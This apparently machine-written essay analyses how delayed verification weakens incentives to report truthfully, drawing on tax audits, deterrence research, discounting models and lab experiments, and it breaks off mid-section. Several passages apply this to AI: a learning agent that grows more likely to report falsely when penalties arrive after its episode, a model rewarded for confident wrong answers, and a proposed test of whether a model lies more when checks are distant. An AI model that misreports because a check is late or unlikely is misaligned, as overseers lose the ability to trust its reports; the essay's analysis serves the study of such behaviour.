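# Delayed verification and the incentive to report truthfully

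## What is delayed, and how a later check can act on an earlier report

Delayed verification means checking a statement some time after it was made, often when other people have already acted on it. Tax agencies and courts work this way. AI developers now face the same situation because they ask their systems questions that nobody can yet settle. The worry is that delay weakens the incentive to answer truthfully. A person who expects no check has little to lose by slightly distorting an answer, and a person whose answer will be checked years later may feel much the same way.

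Income tax returns are a familiar example. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually has three years to claim additional tax, counted from the return's due date or the day it received the return, whichever is later. Someone who filed a 2021 return on 18 April 2022 could therefore face such a claim until 18 April 2025. In Austria the period is seven years, according to *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments* (Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues, 2012). The American period extends to six years for a filer who omitted more than 25% of gross income, and it never ends for one who filed a fraudulent return to evade tax, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Assessment Statute Expiration Date (ASED)*.

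Forecasts can take even longer to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines a long-range forecast as one that looks at least ten years ahead. One of the few serious collections Muehlhauser found was from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts questions such as whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within the next twenty-five years. When Tetlock published his book on the project in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year forecasts had come due. The last were to come due by 2026.

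AI developers face this problem when they ask a language model whether a line of research will work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, ask models to make choices of this kind. In one, a project has trained software agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers. The model must choose whether the project should next give the agents the tools that scientists use, such as tracing citations, or let human experts approve and redirect the agents' decisions. No test available at the time can show which choice is better. Citation counts might show this after some years, though Trehan and Chopra point to earlier work suggesting that citations reflect a laboratory's visibility more than the quality of its research.

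A delay can matter even when it lasts only as long as an experiment. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, observe that a model can propose ideas quickly and cheaply but training runs are slow, so someone has to choose among the ideas before seeing any results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that many promising ideas turn out not to work when tried. A bad choice can also be hard to recognize at first. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, give the example of two pieces of software, one clean and one hasty, that pass the same tests when they are written. The advantage of the clean one shows only later, when it is easier to change.

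### The dates that a delay can move

A report is a statement or answer whose truth the recipient cannot check when it is made. Verification, or a check, later establishes whether the report was true, and the result is the verdict. An audit is a check on only some of the reports. Resolution is when the reporter learns whether anybody checked and, if so, what the verdict was. The sanction is the penalty, or the lost reward, that follows a bad verdict.

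These things can happen months or years apart. Suppose a filer left some income off a return in April 2022 and an examiner established this in autumn 2024. On 4 March 2025 the agency mails a notice of deficiency (a 90-day letter), which gives the filer until 2 June to agree or petition the Tax Court. If the filer does neither, the agency assesses the tax, and the filer must pay it with any penalties and interest. The agency can still do this after the April 2025 deadline because the letter pauses the time limit for assessment. So the report dates from 2022, the verdict from 2024, the resolution from March 2025 and the sanction from summer 2025. A petition would delay the sanction further, because under IRS rules the time limit stays paused until 60 days after the court's final decision.

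A tax filer whom nobody audits still reaches resolution when the deadline for an audit passes, but a fraudulent return has no such deadline. A verdict does not always produce resolution either. A laboratory may discover that a line of research recommended by a model has failed and never feed the result back to the model.

A long wait can also make a forecast hard to judge. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 was precise enough, but the researchers who later tried to judge it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. An agency that measures something well today may have stopped measuring it by the time a forecast falls due.

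"Delay", then, can mean a late verdict, a late sanction or both. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) separates the two in a laboratory game that gives players occasional chances to cheat. A player who cheats learns either in the same round or two rounds later whether the cheating was detected. Any punishment then follows either in the next round or after two further rounds. The timing of punishment is as follows, with the round of the cheating counted as round 1.

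| | Punishment without delay after resolution | Punishment two rounds later than that |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
| Resolution in round 3 | Round 4 | Round 6 |

Two of the arrangements put the punishment in round 4 and differ only in how long the cheater knows about it beforehand. In the standard economic account of choice over time, this difference should not matter, because only the timing of the punishment itself counts. That may be wrong, since people can find the wait itself distressing, as with a medical result.

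### When a false report does not pay

Since the eighteenth century, writers on deterrence have described punishment by its certainty, severity and immediacy. Nagin's *Deterrence* defines certainty as the probability of a sanction given the offence, severity as how onerous the sanction is, and immediacy, which criminologists also call celerity, as the time between the offence and the punishment. Buckenmaier and colleagues use "celerity" more broadly, to include the date of resolution as well. For clarity, this section uses "swiftness" for the time between act and sanction, and discusses resolution separately.

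The arithmetic is simplest when nothing is late. Let a false report bring the reporter a gain *g*. Somebody checks the report with probability *p*, the check exposes the falsehood, and the exposure costs the reporter *F*. The reporter keeps *g* in either case, and *F* includes anything that the reporter has to pay back. On average the false report is worth *g* − *pF*, against zero for a truthful one, so it does not pay when

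*pF* > *g*.

If *g* = 1, *p* = 0.1 and *F* = 15, the expected sanction is 1.5, so a false report loses 0.5 on average and a reporter who goes by averages tells the truth. Lying becomes worthwhile again if *p* drops below one in fifteen, if *F* drops below 10, or if the delay leads the reporter to count the sanction at less than two thirds of its full value. The inequality includes certainty (*p*) and severity (*F*) but not swiftness. Nagin remarks that most modern theories of deterrence also omit swiftness, partly because it is hard to measure.

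The gain may be something other than money, such as the week of work a forecaster saves by guessing, or the immediate approval a model in training gets from a grader for a confident answer.

As Nagin points out, the certainty of punishment, *p*, is the product of a series of probabilities, such as that of arrest and that of conviction given arrest. If a tax agency selects a quarter of doubtful returns, finds the omission in half of those and successfully imposes the penalty in four-fifths of the cases it finds, *p* is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. Delay can lower any of these probabilities, for instance when receipts go missing. It then weakens the incentive to report truthfully by making punishment less certain, and a study that compares early with late punishment has to separate this effect from the effect of lateness itself.

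Forecasts strain the inequality in another way. A taxpayer usually knows about the missing income. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance and then saw it fail to happen may have been perfectly honest. Judgements about research have the same trouble, since, as Pan and colleagues note, the outcome of a piece of work also depends on how well somebody carried it out and on the surroundings. Suppose that a check condemns a share *e* of honest reports along with all the false ones. Honesty now carries an expected cost of its own, *peF*, and the condition becomes

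*p*(1 − *e*)*F* > *g*.

With the numbers above, the incentive to be honest disappears once a third of honest reports fail the check. Forecasting tournaments address this with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she actually believes. Muehlhauser found that some studies that planned to check their forecasts had not used such a rule.

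Many had no concrete plan to check, and he asks how strong the incentive for accuracy could have been without one. A low chance of a check weakens the incentive however long the wait, though this is easy to mistake for an effect of the wait itself. If the reporter thinks the chance of any check is one in a hundred, the expected sanction in the running example is 0.15, even if the check would come tomorrow.

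The baseline also treats *p* as fixed, but some reports affect their own chance of being checked. People will probably run an experiment that a model recommends, but if the model advises against it, often nobody funds it and the advice is never tested. A cautious or lazy adviser could exploit this for a long time.

### Foreseeing a sanction and learning from one

All of this assumes that the reporter knows *p* and *F* beforehand and can act on them. The consequence then affects the report through anticipation, because the reporter foresees it. A consequence can also work through reinforcement, by changing how a person behaves after it has happened. Criminologists draw a similar distinction. Nagin calls the effect of the threat of punishment general deterrence, while specific deterrence is the effect of experiencing punishment on reoffending. The parallel is loose, because going through one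 audit also changes what a person expects from the next.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent chooses its actions by a rule that Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and it uses its accumulated experience to adjust the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Each adjustment is called an update. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, and Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The algorithm scores all the actions in an episode together. Sutton and Barto also require that the agent be able to measure its success "frequently during its lifespan", which is hard to meet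 when training depends on verdicts that take three years.

A very simple agent of this kind might have two actions, a truthful report and a false one, and start by choosing between them at random, without being told the rules. If the checks are immediate, a hundred false reports will gain it 100 and lose it about 150 in sanctions, so its experience will eventually favour truthful reports. A person who has read the rule and believes it can be honest from the first day, but this agent has to lie to learn the same thing. It may also learn slowly, because the chance that ten false reports in a row all escape a check is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

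If the verdict arrives after the episode has ended and the algorithm scores only what happened within the episode, it records a reward of 1 for every false report and 0 for every truthful one. Successive updates therefore make false reports more likely. Raising the penalty *F* from 15 to 150 has no effect, because the penalty is never included in the total reward. A person who learned of the tenfold increase would probably take notice, even with the audit years away.

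Delay therefore causes a different problem for each kind of reporter. If the reporter anticipates the sanction, delay may weaken its effect, but a larger sanction can in principle compensate. If the reporter learns only from what has already happened, someone must first deliver the verdict to the learner and link it to the right report. An algorithm that assigns a late penalty to the agent's most recent action may well punish a truthful answer, and a larger penalty makes that mistake worse.

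People learn about checks both from past audits and from published rules. A language model can be told in its instructions that somebody will check its answers next year, but whether this changes its answers depends on how it was trained to respond to such statements.

Delaying the check on a report has several effects, and they do not all push the same way. The reporter may give less weight to a distant penalty than to a near one, but may also dread the wait. Muehlbacher and colleagues treat these two effects as rival predictions about taxpayers, since a person who expects to spend years fearing an audit can avoid the fear by filing honestly. The link between the act and its consequence also becomes harder to trace, whether in a person's memory or in a training algorithm's records. Reports accumulate too, so a system that makes one judgement a day will have made nearly 1,100 of them before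 the first is checked three years later. By then the forecaster may have retired, or the developers may have replaced the model. The check itself can get worse if records disappear, or better if the event that settles the question has since taken place.

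## How much less a later penalty counts

People care less about a penalty when it is delayed. Economists express this with an annual discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to a consequence one year away relative to the same consequence today. Someone with a factor of 0.95 treats a $1,000 fine due in a year like a $950 fine due now.

In the running example, with a gain of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a sanction of 15, honesty stops paying once the sanction has lost a third of its weight. If *D*(*T*) is the weight of a penalty that arrives *T* years after the report, honesty pays when

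*pF* × *D*(*T*) > *g*.

How long a delay this allows depends on how *D* falls over time, and economists use several formulas for that.

### Formulas for discounting

The standard one is exponential discounting, in which a person marks the penalty down by the same proportion every year:

*D*(*T*) = *δ*^*T*,

where *δ* is the annual discount factor. Putting this into the condition and taking logarithms gives the delay at which honesty stops paying:

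*T* = ln(*g*/*pF*) / ln *δ*.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the longest delay that still keeps a taxpayer honest is about 7.9 years, so the taxpayer would file truthfully even if the sanction came at the end of the three-year American period or the seven-year Austrian one. With a factor of 0.70, the limit is about 1.1 years, and a sanction at the end of either period would come too late.

Hyperbolic discounting makes the weight fall steeply at first and then more gently:

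*D*(*T*) = 1 / (1 + *kT*).

With *k* = 0.25, the first year of delay reduces the weight of the penalty by 20%, but the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only about 7%. In the running example, reporting truthfully is the better choice for delays of up to two years.

A simpler way to capture the steep early drop is present bias, also called beta-delta discounting. The person applies an extra markdown *β* to everything that is not immediate, on top of steady discounting:

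*D*(*T*) = *β* × *δ*^*T* for any delay, and 1 for no delay.

If *β* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.95, a penalty due next week already counts 30% less than an immediate one. It can lose very little more weight before lying becomes the better choice, which happens once the penalty is delayed by a little more than eleven months.

The table gives the weight of a late penalty under each formula and the longest delay at which the penalty still keeps the reporter in the running example honest. The last column shows how large the sanction *F*, originally 15, must be to keep the reporter honest after a delay of three years.

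| Discounting | Weight after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years | Longest delay | *F* needed at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, *δ* = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 7.9 years | 11.7 |
| Exponential, *δ* = 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 1.1 years | 29.2 |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 2.0 years | 17.5 |
| Present bias, *β* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.95 years | 16.7 |

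A slightly larger penalty is enough to deter the present-biased reporter, though an agency that knew only the longest delays might think this reporter the hardest to deter. With a three-year delay, raising *F* from 15 to 17 is enough, while keeping *F* at 15 and cutting the delay to one year is not quite enough. For the steadily impatient reporter with a factor of 0.70, each year of delay greatly weakens deterrence, and a small increase in the penalty achieves little.

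### Making the penalty larger

A late penalty must be 1/*D*(*T*) times as large as an immediate one to deter as strongly. With a three-year delay, a sanction of 15 must rise to 17.5 if the annual factor is 0.95, and to about 44 if it is 0.70. With a seven-year delay and a factor of 0.70, it must rise to about 182.

Interest on old debts automatically offsets some of the discount that filers apply to later penalties. If the whole sanction grew by 7% a year, a filer with an annual discount factor of 0.95 would give it slightly more weight with each year of delay. A filer with a factor of 0.70 would still discount it by about a quarter for each year.

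The law often rules out large increases in the penalty. Tax codes generally tie the penalty to the amount of tax evaded, and a sanction of fifteen times the gain would be extraordinary. Suppose repayment and penalty together cannot exceed three times the gain. With a 10% chance of a check, the expected sanction is then at most 0.3 times the gain, so lying would be profitable even if the check came immediately.

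A reporter's wealth also limits the penalty, since someone who owns only 30 cannot lose 44, whatever the statute allows. If the penalty takes everything this reporter owns and the annual factor is 0.70, the reporter does better by being honest only for delays of up to about three years. A similar limit applies to a company that can go bankrupt and to a forecaster whose employer can do nothing worse than dismiss him.

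Discounting also weakens the effect of longer prison sentences, because the added years come last. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, calculate the effect. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, doubling a five-year sentence increases its weight to the offender by 77%, and doubling a ten-year sentence increases it by 60%. With a factor of 0.74, their estimate for Italian offenders, the increases are 22% and 5%. By the same formula, at 0.74 even a sentence that never ended would count for less than four times as much as its first year.

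Raising the chance of a check avoids this difficulty because it does not require anyone to pay a fine larger than they can afford, though it may be expensive. For a reporter with a factor of 0.70 and a delay of three years, the probability *p* would have to rise from 10% to just under 20%.

*Audit Lags and Taxpayer Compliance* (Eisenhauer, 2006) uses the audit delay to help explain why so many people pay their taxes when penalties are capped and audits are rare. In its model, which spreads the taxpayer's decision over time, full compliance can be the best choice even when evasion has a positive expected gain, whereas conventional analyses predict full compliance only when evasion has no expected gain. The best choice depends on the taxpayer's future income, how much she saves and how averse she is to risk.

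A simpler calculation than his model shows how a delay could have this effect. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 this year and will be living on a pension of $20,000 when any audit comes. She saves nothing and does not discount the future. Suppose also that the value she places on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her income, a common way to represent risk aversion. A dollar lost in retirement then hurts her twice as much as a dollar gained now helps. If evading a dollar of tax carries an expected sanction of 60 cents, she gains 40 cents on average by evading. But losing 60 cents from her pension matters to her as much as losing $1.20 today, so she files honestly.

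If she saved part of her salary, the two periods would be more alike and the effect would shrink. The effect is reversed for a student who expects her income to double, because an expected loss of 60 cents later matters to her only as much as a loss of 30 cents now. The same audit delay could therefore make an older worker more honest and a student less so, even if they were equally patient.

### When the gain is late too

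All these calculations assume that the reporter gets the gain immediately. If it arrives *A* years after the report and the penalty *B* years after it, an exponential discounter applies *δ*^*A* to the gain and *δ*^*B* to the penalty. Honesty then pays when

*pF* × *δ*^(*B* − *A*) > *g*.

How much less a later penalty counts depends only on the time between the gain and the penalty. If a client pays for a forecast only after checking it, the gain and the penalty come at the same time, even if the check takes ten years.

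For a present-biased reporter, postponing the gain has a further advantage. When the gain and the sanction both lie in the future, the reporter multiplies both by *β*, which cancels out. Suppose again that *β* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.95. If the gain is immediate and the sanction comes two years later, the expected sanction weighs 0.95 against a gain of 1, and the reporter lies. Cutting the delay to one year raises that weight to 0.998, still slightly too little to deter the lie. But if the payer holds the gain back for a month and the sanction still follows two years after it, the expected sanction weighs 1.35 times as much as the gain, so delaying the payment by a month has a larger effect than bringing the audit forward by a year.

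Hyperbolic discounting gives a partial version of the same result. With *k* = 0.25 and a three-year gap between gain and penalty, the penalty keeps 57% of its weight relative to the gain if the gain is immediate. If the gain is five years away, the penalty keeps 75%, which is enough to make honest reporting the better choice in the running example.

This also means that a present-biased person can sincerely plan to be honest and then lie. Friehe and Mungan (2024), in *Inmate Assistance Programs*, model this for crime. They set *δ* to 1 to isolate present bias, so the model distinguishes only between now and later. A person considering a future opportunity for crime discounts the gain and the sanction equally, because both are in the future. When the opportunity arrives, the gain is immediate, so the person discounts only the sanction. People therefore commit more crime than they would have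 wanted to beforehand.

In Friehe and Mungan's model, naive offenders expect to be free of present bias in later decisions, while sophisticated ones know that it will affect them again. The paper cites earlier work for the idea of the sophisticated offender, including Friehe and Miceli (2023), whose *Celerity of punishment and deterrence* applies discounting and present bias to the swiftness of punishment. The distinction could matter for reporting. A sophisticated taxpayer has a reason to make it harder for herself to misreport later, for instance by having her bank send its records straight to the tax agency, while a naive one sees no need to.

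There is some evidence that people lie less when the reward for lying is further away. Ruffle and Tobol (2013), in *Honest on Mondays*, asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point earned half an hour's early release from the base on Thursday afternoon. Some soldiers rolled on Sunday, the first day of the Israeli working week, and others on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Honest reports would average 3.5. The average was 3.41 on Sunday and between 3.98 and 4.06 on the other days, a difference worth about twenty minutes of early release per soldier.

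Nobody could have caught a soldier lying, so under the simple condition above, every soldier should have claimed a six, whatever the day. Only 17% did, about the share expected by chance. Something else must have held the soldiers back, perhaps guilt, or embarrassment at being seen leaving three hours early. If a soldier feels guilty at once but gets the reward only on Thursday, a longer wait makes honesty more attractive.

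Ordinary discounting cannot explain an effect of this size. Even at an annual discount factor of 0.70, a four-day delay reduces a reward's value by only 0.4%. Present bias does not fully explain it either, because soldiers exaggerated about as much on Tuesday, two days before their release, as on the day of their release. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that the weekend becomes easier to imagine as it approaches. Yet the amount soldiers said they would pay to leave half an hour early did not rise through the week. The median was 30 shekels on both Sunday and Thursday.

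Some of the difference between days could be a difference between units. The experimenters visited each base only once, so everyone in a unit rolled on the same day, and the 427 soldiers came from 15 units. Ruffle and Tobol adjusted for characteristics such as sex, religion and entrance test scores, and they found no sign that soldiers' reports followed those of others in their unit. The result is suggestive, but I would not redesign a payment system based on it.

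Many gains from false reporting also cannot be postponed. A forecaster who guesses instead of doing a week of work has that week free immediately, and no payment schedule can undo that.

### What offenders' behaviour implies

The calculations so far used illustrative discount factors of 0.95 and 0.70. The best direct evidence on how people discount sanctions comes from crime, though the sanction there is usually prison.

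In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a pardon that released more than 20,000 prisoners, over a third of the prison population. It freed people with less than three years left to serve, but anyone convicted of a new crime would have to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime because one had entered prison earlier. Mastrobuoni and Rivers followed the released prisoners for 17 months, during which about 22% went back to prison.

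An extra month of remaining time deterred people less when their original sentence had been longer. Among people whose original sentence had been under a year, each extra month reduced the share who returned to prison by 1.46 percentage points. The reduction was 0.50 points for original sentences of one to two years and close to zero for those over six years. This is the pattern one would expect if people with long sentences ahead of them gave little weight to months they would serve many years later. If they did not discount, an extra month should deter them equally whether they would serve it after a short new sentence or a long one.

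Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimate an annual discount factor of 0.74 from the shape of this decline, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.83. With this estimate, honesty is the better choice in the running example for delays of up to about 16 months. The ends of the interval give limits of 11 and 26 months.

The factor differed considerably between groups in the sample. It was 0.78 for Italians and 0.66 for foreigners, who may also have known less about Italian law. Offenders with at least 13 years of education had a factor of 0.89, against 0.73 for the rest. People convicted of organizing prostitution, which involves running a business, had a factor of 0.92. With that factor, a deterrent in the running example would last almost five years.

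These figures depend on the assumption that every year in prison is equally unpleasant. If prisoners grew used to prison, the later years of a sentence would deter less for a reason unrelated to impatience. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite studies that found no relation between time served and problems such as depression or anxiety, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Their model also treats a new sentence as starting at once, so it measures how offenders weigh the later years of a sentence. Applying the results to a fine that arrives three years after a tax return requires assuming that people weigh a delayed fine in the same way.

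*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) points to far greater impatience among young Americans. It uses the fact that Florida tries anyone who commits a crime on or after their 18th birthday in adult court, where sentences are much longer. Other influences on crime, such as leaving school or starting a job, should not change suddenly on that birthday, so offending should drop sharply at 18 if young people take the longer sentences into account.

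Lee and McCrary used records of felony arrests between 1995 and 2002 to estimate that the log-odds of offending, a standard transformation of its probability, fell by only 1.8%. The data were precise enough to rule out a fall of 11% or more. They conclude that a 10% increase in sentence length would reduce offending by young people by at most about 1.3%, and that a discount factor as high as 0.95 is hard to reconcile with their results.

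According to Mastrobuoni and Rivers, Lee and McCrary's central estimates are consistent only with annual factors of 0.022 or less, although statistical uncertainty allows higher ones. At a factor of 0.022, a penalty a year away would count for about 2% of an immediate one, and the longest tolerable delay in the running example would be less than six weeks.

Probably few 18-year-olds are that impatient. A better explanation may be that they did not know how much the penalty had changed. In data of this kind, someone who has never heard of a penalty looks the same as someone who does not care about the future. Mastrobuoni and Rivers point to a 2009 study by Hjalmarsson, which found that young Americans underestimate how much harsher sanctions become when they reach adulthood. The Italian offenders, by contrast, were 38 on average and had just left prison early under a rule that applied to all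 of them.

Other studies have asked people how patient they are and compared their answers with their later behavior. *Time discounting and criminal behavior* (Åkerlund and colleagues, 2016) used a 1966 survey that asked 13,606 Swedish 13-year-olds how strongly they would prefer a sum worth about $140 today to ten times as much in five years. If only impatience explains the choice, anyone who would take the smaller sum has an annual discount factor below 0.63.

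The researchers linked the answers to official records over the following 18 years. Children who favoured the immediate money were significantly more likely to become involved in crime, and this relationship was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime. This suggests that what people say about waiting is somewhat related to what they later do. It does not show that impatience caused the crime, since a child who expects adults to break their promises would also take the money now.

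### Why estimates of patience disagree

Estimates for the general population are no more consistent. Mastrobuoni and Rivers reviewed the literature and found annual discount factors from close to 0 to close to 1, with most between 0.7 and 1. In the running example, even that narrower range covers delays from about a year to practically unlimited.

Some of the disagreement may come from studies using different lengths of delay. Suppose again that a person has a *β* of 0.7 and a *δ* of 0.95, and that a researcher who assumes exponential discounting calculates an annual factor from this person's choices. The same preferences will give a factor of about 0.01 if the choices involve a delay of one month, 0.67 if the delay is one year, and 0.92 if it is ten years.

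Uncertainty about punishment can also look like impatience. Suppose a filer has an annual discount factor of 0.95 and thinks the agency has a 10% chance of dropping her case in each year of delay. She will behave as if her discount factor were 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, although part of that discounting reflects how likely she thinks punishment is. The difference matters to the agency because better record-keeping could persuade her that old cases survive, but it would not make her more patient.

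Choices about money can reflect debt as well as impatience. Somebody with expensive debts may take a smaller sum today to save interest, even if he cares about next year as much as this one. Ruffle and Tobol describe a 2001 study by Warner and Pleeter of American military personnel who could leave with either a lump sum or a series of payments worth considerably more. Most took the lump sum, which implied a discount rate above 18% a year, or a discount factor below 0.85. It is hard to tell how many of them were impatient and how many had bills to pay.

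That choice was also about receiving money, whereas a sanction is a loss. In experiments, people often discount future losses less than future gains, a pattern known as the sign effect. A person might give up a fifth of a payment to receive it a year sooner, yet see little advantage in delaying a bill. If her annual discount factor is 0.80 for gains but 0.95 for losses, a sanction three years away keeps 86% of its weight. A researcher who had measured only how she discounts gains would predict 51% and wrongly expect her to lie in the running example.

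Some people would even rather have the loss sooner. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, gave young adults scenarios that varied the type, severity and timing of a sanction, and the respondents strongly and consistently preferred immediate sanctions. Dread of the wait is one possible reason. The preference was weaker for financial sanctions, which are the usual kind for a false tax return. For anyone who prefers immediate punishment, a later one is worse, so the discount factor for that loss is above 1.

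Laboratory games avoid many of these measurement problems, but they cannot easily test discounting over years. In the cheating game that Buckenmaier and colleagues ran, a delay lasted only a couple of rounds, too short for any plausible annual discount factor to make a noticeable difference. Even without discounting, cheating raised a player's expected earnings in a round from about 4.2 units to about 6.5, after subtracting the expected punishment. So if delay changes behaviour in a game like this, steady discounting is not the reason.

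### Time preferences that language models state

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions about money. If it prefers $1,000 today to $1,200 in a year but switches to the later payment at $1,250, its answers imply an annual factor of 0.80. Researchers could use that factor in the honesty condition to calculate how long verification can be delayed before the model stops reporting truthfully, but the result may be misleading.

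A discount factor calculated from a model's choice between an earlier and a later sum of money would probably mean very little. The model will receive neither sum, and its answer may simply be what a sensible adviser would write, since its training text includes many discussions of interest rates, patience and saving. Whether it gives false answers to other questions depends on how its developers trained it. If they rewarded confident answers that later turned out to be wrong, the model may keep giving them however patient it appears in a conversation about money. The implied factor is also unrelated to the discount factor that engineers set in many reinforcement learning algorithms, which controls how much late rewards count during training.

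Stated preferences are an imperfect guide to behavior, even for people. The soldiers in Ruffle and Tobol's study exaggerated more as the week went on, but they did not say that early release had become more valuable to them. There is less reason to expect a language model's stated preferences to match its behavior, because the sums in the question have no consequences for it.

A more direct test would use questions to which the researchers already know the answers. They could tell the model in one version that somebody will check its answer tomorrow, and in another that somebody will check it in three years, keeping the rest of the instructions identical. If the rate of false answers stayed the same, the stated discount factor would be irrelevant to this kind of report. If false answers became more common with the later date, the model might be giving less weight to a distant penalty, or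 it might think a check in three years is unlikely to happen. Stating the probability of a check in both versions would help separate these explanations, provided that the model's answers respond to stated probabilities at all.

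## When waiting for a check makes people more honest

In two laboratory experiments on tax, people paid more of what they owed when they had to wait to find out about an audit. Discounting implies the opposite, that a check deters less the later it comes. Dread is one possible explanation. If waiting for a possible loss is unpleasant, someone who files a false report feels discomfort from the day she hands it in, and a longer wait adds to it.

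### What dread adds to the calculation

Discounting formulas leave out what people feel while they wait for a penalty. In a 1987 paper, *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, the economist George Loewenstein argued that people also enjoy or suffer future events in advance, which economists call anticipatory utility. This could explain why some people choose to get a painful event over with. Muehlbacher and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which people who faced an electric shock preferred to have it sooner.

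With dread included, honesty pays in the running example when

*pF* × *D*(*T*) + *W*(*T*) > *g*,

where *W*(*T*) is how much the prospect of worrying for *T* years counts against a false report today. The first term shrinks as the delay grows and the second one grows, so the effect of a delay depends on which changes faster.

For a reporter with an annual discount factor of 0.95, a year's delay reduces the weight of the expected sanction for lying by 0.075, from 1.5 to 1.425. If a year of worry outweighs that reduction, the delay makes lying less attractive. For a reporter with a factor of 0.70, the reduction is 0.45, so the worry would have to be six times as bad. Each further year of delay brings a smaller reduction, but the reporter discounts that year's worry by the same proportion, so the comparison comes out the same way for every year unless the worry fades. Dread is therefore most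 likely to outweigh discounting for patient people, who gain little from postponing a penalty.

Loewenstein's model dealt with events that people know are coming. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the idea in 2001 to events that may never happen. In that case, the unpleasant feeling is anxiety about the outcome, and it lasts until people learn what the outcome is. Buckenmaier and colleagues explain that this anxiety should depend on both the chance of detection and the size of the punishment.

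The timing of the verdict then matters as well as the timing of the fine. Suppose a tax agency checks one return in ten. If it announces its verdicts at once and collects the fines later, only the evaders it caught have a fine to dread. If it withholds the verdicts, every evader has reason to worry, including the nine in ten who will never pay a fine.

### Two tax experiments

Muehlbacher and colleagues tested whether discounting or dread was stronger with 52 students at the University of Trento in Italy. Each student earned €20 by solving crossword puzzles, owed €6 of it in tax and put whatever they chose to pay into an envelope. The chance of an audit was one in six. Evaders who were caught had to pay the missing tax plus a penalty of twice that amount. Someone who paid nothing saved €6 but had to pay €18 if caught. That made the expected payment €3, so evasion was profitable on average.

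For 25 of the students, an experimenter outside the room immediately rolled a die to decide whether to open the envelope. The other 27 handed in their envelopes and came back three weeks later for the die roll. Everyone knew the procedure before paying. The first group also had to return after three weeks, but only to fill in a questionnaire.

Of the students who faced an immediate audit, 28% paid in full, compared with 59% of those who had to wait. Waiting also seems to have led evaders to pay more, since their median payment was €4 in the group that waited and nothing in the other.

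With so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in full payment runs from about 6 to 57 percentage points. If two of the sixteen students who waited and paid in full had evaded instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

The delay may also have made it harder for students to pay if they were caught. A student caught at once still had the €20, while one caught three weeks later might have spent it and had to find €18 elsewhere. Muehlbacher and colleagues note another limitation, that they announced the exact date of the possible audit. A taxpayer who knows the date probably thinks about the audit more than one who knows only that a letter could come any time in the next three years.

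Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016) used a much shorter wait and many more decisions in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*. In Vienna, 126 students filed taxes in 22 rounds. In most rounds, they had an income of 3,000 units and owed 900 in tax. They were told that the chance of an audit was about 15%. Anyone caught evading had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount, so evading 100 units of tax cost 30 on average.

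Some students learned after each round whether an audit had taken place and what they owed. The rest learned this only at the end of round 22. On average, students with immediate feedback paid 50.6% of the tax due, and those who had to wait paid 69.5%.

In this experiment, the experimenters paid everyone at the end of the session based on the result of one randomly drawn round, so late feedback did not postpone any fine. The two groups differed only in when they received information, so discounting cannot explain why one paid more than the other. The whole session also lasted only about half an hour.

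Dread does not explain the pattern well either. A student who dreads the final verdict has the longest wait ahead in round 1 and almost none in round 22, so dread should have had its largest effect at the beginning. But the gap at the start was too small to distinguish from chance. It widened because students with immediate feedback paid less and less over the rounds, while those without feedback paid about the same share throughout. Worry could have grown as unresolved evasions accumulated, but only one round counted for payment, so a student who evaded in twenty rounds could still be fined for only one.

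Students who had to wait also rated the tax authorities as less fair, at 4.7 on a nine-point scale against 6.4 among the others, and were somewhat more willing to say that cheating on taxes can be justified. Kogler and colleagues suggest that long uncertainty might make people more honest for a while but less honest later. Their experiment could not test this, because nobody in the waiting group made another decision after receiving the feedback.

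### Separating the verdict from the punishment

Buckenmaier and colleagues used a cheating game to separate the effects of late verdicts from those of late punishments. At a Harvard laboratory, 296 participants tried to guess which of 32 cards the computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 units and a wrong one 4. In four of the 28 rounds, players could cheat by having the computer supply the right card. Each time they cheated, they had a 25% chance of being caught. Players who were caught lost 10 units, missed a round and had to wait a minute.

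To make cheating feel wrong, the experimenters deducted 50 units, worth $5, from a fund for the charity Doctors Without Borders each time a participant cheated. However, only one participant's decisions in each session affected the actual donation.

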